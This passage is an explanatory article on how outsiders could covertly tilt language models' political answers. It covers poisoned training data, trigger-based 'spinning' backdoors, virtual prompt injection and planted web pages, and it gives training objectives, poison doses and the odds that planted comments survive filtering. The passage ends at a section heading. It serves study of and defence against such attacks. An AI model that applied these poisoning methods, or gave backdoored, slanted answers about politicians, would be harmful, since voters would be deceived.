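# Covert Political Manipulation of Language Models through Poisoned Data and Planted Propaganda

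## What counts as covert manipulation, and where can an outsider intervene?

Covert political manipulation of a language model is an attempt by an outsider to change what the model tells people about politics without the consent of the company that built it or the knowledge of the people who use it. A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a text should continue. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are LLMs that developers have trained further to hold a conversation. These models draw what they say about politics from text, much of it from the open web, where anyone can publish. An outsider can put text where a developer will collect it for training, or publish pages that a chatbot will find when it looks something up.

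People do ask these systems political questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have consulted a chatbot while deciding how to vote.

### One question on its way through a chatbot

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether Maren Holt, an invented finance minister, handled last year's budget well.

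Some of the answer comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The model learns about Holt from all the news reports, party pages, forum arguments and reader comments in that text that mention her, not from an entry someone wrote for it.

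The training data is too large for anyone to read in full. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training text exceeds 10 trillion tokens. That text includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages collected by OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists Common Crawl, along with pages collected by a crawler named ClaudeBot.

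Several parties share control over this text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces the path of a comment that a stranger leaves under a web article. The site's owner decides whether strangers can post, whoever runs the crawler decides what it captures, and the model's developer decides what survives filtering. The stranger has little or no direct say in these decisions, but chooses the words and how many sites to try, and needs no access to the developer's systems. So at this stage an outsider who dislikes Holt can publish articles about her, or comment under other people's, and hope that some of this text reaches the training data.

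A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Given the question about Holt, it might add three more questions or a tabloid-style paragraph. Post-training turns it into an assistant. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the standard recipe. The developer first trains the model on sample answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. Post-training largely determines whether the chatbot responds to the voter's question by giving a verdict on the budget, setting out both sides or declining to answer.

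Here the developer chooses most of the text. OpenAI and its vendors write some of it, with help from experienced professionals, and OpenAI generates additional text with its earlier models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) contrasts pretraining data, which anyone on the web can reach, with later stages, where attacks assume access that ordinary web users lack.

The barrier has gaps. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though it adds that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less. Users could also influence training. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations, depending on a user's settings, and Anthropic may train on chats that users report through its feedback buttons. In principle,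 an organised group could use those buttons to get chosen chats into the training data. Finally, when a company builds its product on somebody else's model, the supplier could have tampered with the model before handing it over.

Neither stage of training can supply this morning's news about Holt, so chatbots use live search for it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information. It typically rewrites the question as one or more short queries (here perhaps "Maren Holt budget analysis") and may send them to outside search providers. After reviewing the first results, it may send narrower queries. It then writes an answer, often with citations that the user can open. Searching adds the retrieved text to the model's input alongside the question, without changing the model's weights.

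A page's owner controls its text, while search providers and OpenAI's own ranking determine whether it appears in search results. An outsider can write or alter a page about Holt and open it to OpenAI's search crawler, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee that any page will appear. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search, and a site can allow one and block the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so one planted page can end up in a model's training data and in its search results.

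### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Suppose Maren Holt's supporters publish a few hundred documents in which every mention of her name is followed by praise, and the documents end up in a future model's training data. The model learns the pattern and gives flattering answers when a question contains the words "Maren Holt". It still answers questions about pensions, football or the opposition leader as it would have without the documents.

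This hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the word, name or topic that sets it off is its trigger. Here the trigger is Holt's name. Researchers use the term "model spinning" for a backdoor that changes only the sentiment or viewpoint of an answer. Poisoning does not have to involve a backdoor. If the supporters had planted documents that made the model more favourable to tax cuts in every conversation, they would have poisoned it without a trigger.

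The trigger helps the attacker avoid detection. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor, because the behaviour appears only under specific conditions. A developer who tests the model on a thousand political questions, none of them about Holt, will not find the backdoor.

Political triggers have a weakness, though. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal use, or users will grow suspicious. A saboteur can pick a nonsense string that nobody types by accident, but a propagandist needs a word that voters do type, and any of them might notice the manipulation.

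### Whose slant, and was it deliberate?

Plenty of political slant in chatbots arises without outside interference. Developers shape political behaviour on purpose, and some say so openly. Anthropic (2026) says its post-training aims to match the assistant's behaviour to the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. It also tests Claude with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, with each pair making the same request from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time without added instructions. The figure was 60.2% on Anthropic's own site, where the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that includes engaging even-handedly. The developer's own instructions can therefore be associated with a difference of almost 19 percentage points in a politically relevant behaviour.

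A critic may think a developer has chosen badly, but it is still the developer's choice, and the critic knows whom to complain to. A developer that hid a slant of its own would also be acting covertly, but that would be a different problem because the developer, not an outsider, would be responsible.

A model can also acquire a slant without anyone intending it. Ceron and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three models whose data is public, and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They found between 1.66 and about 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. They then asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements taken from European voting-advice tools. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances had a correlation of 0.88 with those in the data (1 would be a perfect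 correspondence), and most of the models showed the link before any post-training. Eight issues is a small sample and a correlation cannot establish causation, but the result fits the explanation that models pick up the leanings of whatever people happened to write.

Propaganda complicates this because the same article can fall on either side of the line. If a state news agency publishes propaganda online for its own citizens and crawlers collect it along with everything else, the propaganda is merely present. If the agency copies the article to hundreds of sites that hardly any people visit, hoping that chatbots will absorb or cite it, that is deliberate planting, now often called "LLM grooming". Because the wording may be identical in both cases, evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as leaked plans, public statements, or a pattern of publication that makes no sense for human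 readers.

### Weights and pages

It matters a good deal whether a false claim about Holt sits in a model's weights or on a web page.

A model's weights contain no readable record of which document a claim came from. When the model answers from its weights alone, it cites no source for a voter to check. The developer cannot simply delete the claim from the weights, and Graf and colleagues warn that a remedy may require retraining the model from scratch.

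The effect can fade, however. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, then gave their models ordinary post-training without poison. At the highest dose of poison, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters (weights), kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept under 15%. The largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, far too few to establish what would happen in a commercial system.

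A tilt could in principle also pass from an older model to its successor, because OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of GPT-6 Astra's training data.

A planted page stops influencing new answers once the site's owner takes it down or the search provider stops returning it. The chatbot may also list the page among its sources, which can reveal its influence. But OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and they only help users who look at them.

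Planted text also reaches a model more slowly through training data than through live search. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended around May 2026 and the model reached the EU market on 3 September, so an article first published in July came too late for that crawl. For live search, OpenAI says that a change in a site's crawler permissions takes effect in roughly 24 hours. Somebody who wants to damage Holt before next week's election therefore has little reason to target training data, which is much better suited to changing how models describe a war for years to come.

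Outside researchers can detect propaganda that a chatbot retrieves far more easily than propaganda in its training data. A researcher who finds a propaganda page can ask a chatbot a question and see whether it cites the page, but has no way to look up whether the model trained on it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum contents. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin evaluated 38 of these summaries and complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not give the version.

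### Three levels of evidence

Claims about political manipulation rest on evidence of very different strength, and news coverage tends to run the levels together.

The weakest claim is that an attack is possible in an experiment, where researchers control the model. Souly and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 planted documents were enough to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is solid evidence about a mechanism, but the experiment involved no politics and no real attacker. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Graf and colleagues simulated their planted comments because posting them on real websites could have harmed users.

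A stronger claim is that someone has attempted covert manipulation in practice, meaning that an identifiable actor has published material, apparently to reach models. Attempts can fail, so millions of articles from one network are evidence of effort, and perhaps of a budget, but not of what any chatbot tells its users.

The strongest claim is that manipulation has been shown to work on deployed systems. Supporting it requires a chatbot that the public uses, an answer that favors the planted position, and good reason to think the planted material caused this. When the chatbot uses live search, an audit can come close to supplying all three. The auditor asks the chatbot a fixed set of questions, scores the answers and records which pages it cites.

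The same standard is much harder to meet for training data. An unsourced answer that flatters Holt looks the same whether her supporters poisoned the data, the press liked her, or the developer's post-training made the model polite about everyone. NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world and lists only a few documented cases. One involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. But Tay updated itself in real time from what users wrote to it, whereas GPT-6 Astra learned from datasets that OpenAI assembled before release. OpenAI states that it did not train the model on users' conversations with it.

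## How does a propaganda backdoor work?

Early backdoors in language software made models produce wrong outputs. A review classifier would label a hostile review "positive" if it contained the trigger, or a translation program would produce a fixed phrase unrelated to the original. Such backdoors are of little use to a propagandist, because anyone who compares the output with the input can see the mistake. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) developed a backdoor technique called model spinning, which need not produce such mistakes.

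A propaganda backdoor relies on the fact that many tasks have more than one good answer. If ten journalists summarise the same article about Maren Holt's budget, they will write ten different summaries, some kinder to her than others, and an editor might accept them all. A spun summariser still aims for an acceptable summary, but favours a kind one whenever Holt's name appears. In the paper's terms, the model performs both a main task (summarising the article) and a meta-task, which is a second goal chosen by the attacker. That goal might be a positive tone, an insulting one, or support for a particular claim. Formally, the meta-task is a test that returns 1 if the model's output serves the attacker's goal and 0 if it doesn't.

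Spinning therefore requires a task with more than one correct output. An attacker cannot spin a model that only labels reviews as positive or negative, because the only way to bias its output is to make it give the wrong label.

The attacker can't choose the articles either, so the backdoor, which Holt's name triggers, has to work on articles by her opponents as well as her friends.

### Training a model towards two goals

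The obvious way to build such a model is to train it on thousands of articles about Holt, each paired with a flattering summary. In 2021 this data was hard to get, because a newly appointed minister has few articles about her and no existing stock of flattering summaries. Someone would have had to write the summaries by hand, since a program that could write them was what the attacker was trying to build.

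Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a summariser by using a second model to score its output. For sentiment, the second model was an existing classifier trained on Yelp reviews to tell positive text from negative. The training program adjusted the summariser's weights to improve the score and left the classifier's weights unchanged.

To adjust the summariser's weights, the training program must calculate how a tiny change in each one would change the score. But the classifier takes words as input, and the summariser either chooses a word or doesn't. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the chosen word, and therefore the score, the same, so the calculation can't show how to adjust the weights.

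The solution is to skip the choosing. At each position in the summary, the summariser gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "Holt's budget was" it gives 50% to "criticised", 30% to "debated" and 20% to "praised" (the figures are invented). The classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov averaged the embeddings of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, and fed the classifier this blend, which they call a pseudo-word. A slightly higher probability for "praised" now makes the blend slightly more positive and the score slightly better, so the training program knows which way to push. In symbols, the classifier's verdict on the summary of an article $x$ is

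$$\phi\big(\sigma(\theta(x)) \times W\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the summariser and $\theta(x)$ its raw scores for the candidate words. The function $\sigma$ (softmax) turns those scores into probabilities, $W$ is the classifier's table of embeddings, and $\phi$ is the rest of the classifier.

The full training objective has four parts:

$$\ell = \alpha\,L_{\text{main}}(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{meta}}(x^*,z) + \frac{\alpha\,L_{\text{main}}(x^*,\tilde{y}) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{meta}}(x,\bar{z})}{c}$$

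The total loss $\ell$ is the number that training tries to make small. Each $L$ is the loss on one job. Its subscript identifies the main task or the meta-task, and the brackets after it hold the input and the target. An ordinary article is $x$, and $y$ is its human-written summary. A copy of the article with the trigger in it is $x^*$, and $\tilde{y}$ is the summary that goes with the copy. The label that the attacker wants from the classifier, say "positive", is $z$, and $\bar{z}$ is the opposite label. In order, the four terms train the model to:

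- summarise ordinary articles well
- write summaries that the classifier labels positive when the trigger is present
- go on summarising properly when the trigger is present
- keep the positive slant out of its other summaries, by pushing those towards the opposite label

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the main task and the meta-task. In the summarisation tests, an existing algorithm chose it. The constant $c$ scales down the last two terms. Each meta-task loss depends on the probability the classifier assigns. If it assigns a triggered summary an 80% probability of being positive, $L_{\text{meta}}(x^*,z)$ is about 0.22, and at 20% it is about 1.61.

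The scaled-down terms matter a great deal. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the quality of summaries with ROUGE-1, which scores from 0 to 100 how much a summary's words overlap with those of a human-written one. With $c$ set to 4, summaries of triggered articles scored 40.2. When they removed the last two terms, the score fell to 1.8, because the model had learned to produce text that the classifier labelled positive 99.5% of the time but that no longer summarised the articles.

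Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov didn't need real articles about the trigger to make the triggered articles. They took existing training articles, found a name that appeared in both the article and its summary, and replaced it with the trigger throughout both. A report about some other politician becomes a report about Holt, but the tone of its summary doesn't change, so only the classifier pushes the model towards praise. They also tried replacing a random word in the article alone with the trigger. This shifted sentiment less and taught the model never to mention the trigger in its summaries, which is a problem if the backdoor is meant to praise someone by name.

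### What the spun models wrote

The main tests used BART, a summarisation model with 140 million parameters, trained on about 204,000 BBC news articles. The trigger was usually the word "Bolshevik". The table, with figures from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, shows how many summaries received the label the attacker wanted. For "success" and "disaster", a different classifier judged whether the summary supported that idea.

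| Spin | Ordinary model | Spun model, no trigger | Spun model, trigger | ROUGE-1 with trigger (ordinary model: 41.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 40.2 |
| Negative | 58.8% | 58.8% | 73.6% | 41.2 |
| Toxic | 31.3% | 31.3% | 48.9% | 40.3 |
| "Success" | 14.6% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
| "Disaster" | 9.3% | 8.0% | 47.6% | 37.8 |

The spun models were almost indistinguishable from the ordinary one when the trigger was absent. Adding the trigger raised the share of positive summaries by 24 percentage points and lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.5 points. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), a forerunner of the paper, describes positive spin as harder to achieve than negative spin because news leans negative. Positive spin still produced the larger shift in the finished paper, perhaps because fewer summaries were positive at the start.

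One of the test articles is about a lion that escaped from the Karoo National Park in South Africa through a hole under a fence. Rangers have found its tracks and expect to recapture it. The article also mentions that a lion had killed a tourist the week before, at a different park near Johannesburg. The ordinary model's summary is simply that a three-year-old lion has escaped. With the trigger in the article, the model spun for negative sentiment adds that this came "a week after a woman was mauled by a lion". The addition is true and comes from the article, but a reader who sees only the summary may well assume that it was the same lion. Its ROUGE-1 score, 42.9, is not far below the ordinary summary's 47.6. (The positive version has "a badass lion" escaping, which is less subtle.)

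The summaries in the paper's second example are worse. The source article is an election report from Livingston, a former mining area in Scotland, in which a Labour candidate complains of a lack of progress under the Scottish government. The negative summary describes local people as disappointed by a lack of progress in mining. The positive one is set on the banks of the River Clyde, which the article never mentions. Both scored higher on ROUGE-1 than the ordinary model's summary. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that ROUGE does not measure truthfulness, and they did not have anyone check the facts. When they report that a spun model kept its accuracy, they mean that its wording stayed close to a human's.

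The backdoor was also unreliable. In the positive test, about a third of the triggered summaries were not positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov blame the position of the trigger in some articles and the content of others, since some news is too negative for a summary to be both coherent and positive. Results also varied by trigger. "Twitter" raised the share of positive summaries to 69.5%, but "United Nations" raised it only to 50.9%. A made-up person, "Mark De Man", raised it to 68.0%, so the method also works for a name with no history in the news.

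Results on other tasks were mixed. With the trigger present, the share of positive outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues a text, rose from 48.3% to 94.4%, with slightly less fluent predictions. Without the trigger, the share fell to 34.8%, a side effect one would expect from a term that pushes ordinary outputs the other way. In German-to-English translation, positive outputs rose from 31.2% to 53.6%, but the standard accuracy score dropped from 39.4 to 32.1, which users might notice.

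### Keeping the model or passing it on

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe two uses for a spun model. In one, which they call a platform attack, the attacker keeps the model and uses it to influence readers directly. For example, Holt's supporters could run an account that posts automatic summaries of the day's news, and the model would slant every story about her without anyone having to edit the posts. This attack doesn't involve any other company's model.

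The other use is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something that another developer will build on. Training from scratch is expensive, so developers download models and datasets that other people have made. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three points of entry, each time with a victim who then trained a summariser in the normal way:

- **A poisoned dataset.** They used a spun model to write positive summaries and added these to the victim's training data. The victim's summariser produced positive output for 53.7% of triggered articles, against 41.2% for a clean one.
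- **A compromised general model.** The victim downloaded a spun model that had only been through pretraining and turned it into a summariser. The figure was 47.6%.
- **A compromised summariser.** The victim took a finished, spun summariser and trained it further on clean data. The figure was 44.8%.

The dataset route preserved about half of the original 24-point shift, and the last route preserved only about 15% of it. The dataset route was also the most conspicuous, since it involved 79,960 slanted summaries, or 28% of the enlarged dataset. An outsider would struggle to add that many without being noticed.

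Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that third parties can now publish trained models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face, and that those who adopt the models have little way of knowing what they were trained on. The publisher controls the whole training process and can therefore poison any share of the data. A local newspaper that used a poisoned model to answer questions about its archive would pass on the publisher's slant to its readers.

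### From summarisers to chatbots

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov presented their work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They turned to a classifier because slanted text was hard to produce in bulk, but an attacker can now ask a chatbot to write thousands of slanted answers about a politician.

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, built their attack on this. A poisoned chatbot behaves as though somebody had added a secret instruction to the user's question, although nobody has. Yan and colleagues call the missing instruction a virtual prompt. If $X_t$ is the set of questions about the chosen topic and $p$ is the virtual prompt, the poisoned model $M$ answers a question $x$ as follows:

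$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to } x \text{ with } p \text{ added} & \text{if } x \text{ is in } X_t\\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The trigger is a topic rather than a particular word. The attacker only needs a way to get some examples into the post-training data, not control over how the developer trains the model. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question with an answer that another language model wrote under the secret instruction. The instruction does not appear in the data, so the model can learn it only from the answers.

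Yan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early open chat model trained on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. In one test the topic was Joe Biden, then US president, and the virtual prompt asked for a subtly more negative tone. They put 200 questions about Biden to each model and had ChatGPT rate the answers. The clean model gave no negative answers. After training with 52 poisoned examples, 0.1% of the data, 40% of the answers were negative. Half as many examples gave 26%, and ten times as many gave 44.5%. More poison than that made no further difference, probably because some questions leave no opening for criticism. (One asked whom Biden had served under as vice president.)

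These results are much more worrying than those for the summariser, where the attack required poisoning 28% of a dataset, though the two experiments used different models and measures. The poisoning also barely changed answers on comparable topics, and the quality of answers to general instructions fell only from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10. The rated quality of answers about Biden himself fell from 7.3 to 5.3, but Yan and colleagues found the slant hard to spot by eye without looking things up.

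The effect varied on other topics. Negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect that a model's existing slant is harder to override when its pretraining data contains a long-running debate on the subject. If they're right, a new minister like Holt would be an easier target than abortion. Positive answers about Biden had less room to increase because they already made up 82.5% of the clean model's answers. Poisoning raised that to 93%.

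Later experiments support the negative half of this. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, mixed at most 100 hostile answers about Biden into 5,000 training examples. They were simulating an accident, in which a company's collection of news articles happens to lean one way, but deliberate poisoning would have the same effect on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned significant bias through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the poisoned version of GPT-4o mini. Across all their poisoning experiments, which also covered 24 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models generally learned the bad behaviour more readily. Yan and colleagues had seen little difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but they tested a much narrower range of sizes.

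In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about a well-known public figure, whom they don't name, and 100 pairs on other subjects. Between 73% and 88% of each model's answers about that person were then negative. Half of the training set was poisoned, so this result is much less impressive than Yan's with 0.1%.

In 2026, Das and colleagues reran Virtual Prompt Injection and four other attacks on Yan's three topics. They had GPT-5-nano score how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1, and the clean model averaged 0.13. With 5% poison, the negative attack on Biden raised the score to 0.45. None of the positive attacks got it below 0.10, even when the training set was entirely poisoned. Das and colleagues conclude that positive bias is harder to instil, at least in a model that is already friendly. That may be true,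 but a negativity score is a poor test of it, because a balanced answer and a gushing one could both score close to zero.

### Leanings from harmless-looking data

In all of these experiments, someone reading the training data could in principle notice that the answers about Biden were oddly hostile, but newer work uses data without that clue. Cloud and colleagues (2025) coined the term "subliminal learning" for a model picking up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, such as a fondness for owls from strings of numbers. Betley and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), found that training on innocuous facts about Hitler could lead a model to adopt his persona. In work closer to propaganda, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used harmless-looking fine-tuning data to give GPT-4.1 and several open models a liking for the United Kingdom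 or Ronald Reagan. The researchers could also make such a liking appear only when a trigger was present.

They mostly tested the models by asking them to name their favourites in various categories. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president has acquired a preference, but the test does not show whether it would also give slanted advice on tax policy.

### Current models and models in public use

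Much of this evidence comes from old models. BART and GPT-2 are tiny by today's standards, and Alpaca dates from 2023. Even the 2026 repetition by Das and colleagues used Llama 2, also from 2023. The newest commercial model any of these researchers poisoned is GPT-4.1, and none of them tried to poison GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or anything else of that generation. The trend Bowen and colleagues found gives no reason to think that size alone protects a model, but it can't show how much poison would get through the checks that a large developer now applies to its post-training data.

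The experiments on OpenAI's models are also limited because they used the company's fine-tuning service, which lets a customer train a private copy of a model. The researchers therefore biased their own copies, not the model the public uses in ChatGPT. To bias ChatGPT, an attacker would have to get the examples into OpenAI's own training data. Yan and colleagues call this a significant obstacle because post-training data "is not easily accessible".

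None of these studies reports finding a propaganda backdoor in a model that the public uses. Min and colleagues came closest to looking for one. They asked GPT-4o and four open models 360 questions on twelve sensitive topics, and flagged a model when it gave nearly the same answer every time and most of the others disagreed with it. They found such cases in nine of the twelve topics. For example, Mistral 7B was uniformly positive about Tesla's handling of Autopilot safety, while the other models raised concerns.

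Min and colleagues caution that a flag does not prove intent or a backdoor. In their own results, one flag was for the untouched Llama 3.1's negative answers about the same public figure they had chosen for their poisoning experiment. Those answers got a suspicion score of 85 out of 100, while flagged answers from the copy of Llama 3.1 they had deliberately poisoned against that person averaged 87.5. To tell the two models apart, an investigator would need records of how each was trained, or evidence from inside the model.

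## Can text planted on the web reach the training data?

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get anything into a large dataset, and found two ways to do it.

One attack targets datasets of captioned images, which their makers often publish as lists of web addresses rather than as the images themselves. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the listed sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one controls what the downloader receives from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each of which lists hundreds of millions of images.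 They bought some expired domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other way was to time false edits to Wikipedia's predictable snapshot schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a false edit that is live when Wikipedia copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got false text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits, and they expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

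They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain trick, and found none. After their warning, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal when an image has changed.

This showed that a web-scale dataset can be poisoned, but neither route covers much of the political text a language model is trained on. The first route was demonstrated mainly on images. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, puts Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks at 0.04% of the tokens used in the main stage of training, and pages from Common Crawl at 76%. Carlini and colleagues thought Common Crawl was harder to protect than Wikipedia because nobody has a trusted copy of the web to check it against.

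### From web page to training set

The makers of Olmo 3 published their data and the software that prepared it, so outsiders can follow a page through every step of the preparation. Suppose one of Maren Holt's supporters praises her budget in a comment under a newspaper article.

First, a crawler has to fetch the page. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared news sites that have this file and found that 60.0% of the reputable sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, versus 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. Crawlers don't have to comply, but if they do, they can still fetch a propagandist's pages while collecting fewer reputable pages that contradict them.

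Next, a program extracts plain text from the page's code, discarding menus, buttons and other clutter. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared extraction methods and found that models trained on text from either of two specialised extractors scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of tests than models trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text. Developers therefore have good reasons unrelated to poisoning for choosing an extractor, but their choice also affects whether readers' comments are kept or discarded.

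Rule-based filters then remove pages from blocklisted sites, pages that are very short or very long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A language filter removes everything that isn't in English. For Olmo 3, these steps cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion pages. The software deletes identical pages, then near-identical ones, then long passages that recur across pages. This removes most copies of an article posted on hundreds of sites. It affects comments much less, because two newspaper articles remain different pages even if the same comment appears under both, and the last step only looks for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words.

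Finally, a classifier scores the quality of each page. Low-scoring pages are dropped and the best can appear up to seven times, so a comment under a well-written article might enter the training data more than once. Olmo 3 trained on 3.15 billion web documents, little more than 1% of the number that entered the filtering pipeline. Some developers also have another language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose.

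### The odds for a public comment

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a planted comment is to get through all this, apart from the rewriting, which they tested separately. They multiplied three probabilities, each of which assumes success at the stage before:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page survives filters})$$

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4%. They then took stored copies of such pages, swapped the real comments for their own and ran the result through the Olmo 3 tools. Their comments were short questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words. The extractor kept 71.9% of them. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of those passed the quality filter. Together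 the filters let through 5.5%. The whole calculation is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the stages multiply to the lower figure.)

If an attacker needs 250 surviving documents, the number Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a gibberish backdoor, they would have to try about 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, pages. Most of those pages have nowhere to comment, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

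Other details raise the estimate again. In a larger sample, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only those pages raises the estimate from 190,000 to more than 800,000. Graf and colleagues also posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments a moderator or spam filter would delete before a crawler arrived. This is probably the weakest part of the estimate, because deleting unwanted comments is a moderator's job.

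Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 documents. The comparison slightly overstates the attacker's influence. To reach 0.13%, the attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows it, and each successful comment would add a few dozen words to someone else's page, not a whole article.

Still, the filters gave little protection against the content of planted comments. Pages with planted comments passed at 5.5%, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. One of the comments that passed said that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters assess a page as a whole, so whether a short comment passes depends mostly on the article above it. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 reword false claims over several rounds to improve their chances of passing, but this made no significant difference.

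### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertising fails as a way to plant text in the training data, although it looks easier because anyone with a budget can place text on thousands of sites. Most online ads load only when a browser runs the code in a page, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad.

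They then reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most ad slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held the ad in a separate frame, which the browser seals off from the rest of the page. The few slots with readable text contained automatic topic suggestions from Google or stray code. Holt's supporters could buy ads that voters would see, but these crawlers would not collect the text.

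A real propaganda operation ran into the same problem by accident. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl for pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that redistribute state media. Common Crawl had captured many of them, but their text loads through code, and the copies that DFRLab checked contained no articles. Common Crawl did capture press releases on the same sites, which did not depend on code.

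Rewriting pages removes some kinds of poison more reliably than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages, a nonsense trigger in 6.7%, and the claim that one company is better than another in 65.3%. If a developer rewrote every page this way, the 0.13% would fall only to about 0.09%. This is discouraging for anyone defending against political manipulation, because "Holt's budget was a success" is an ordinary sentence that a faithful paraphrase will keep.

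### What has already got in

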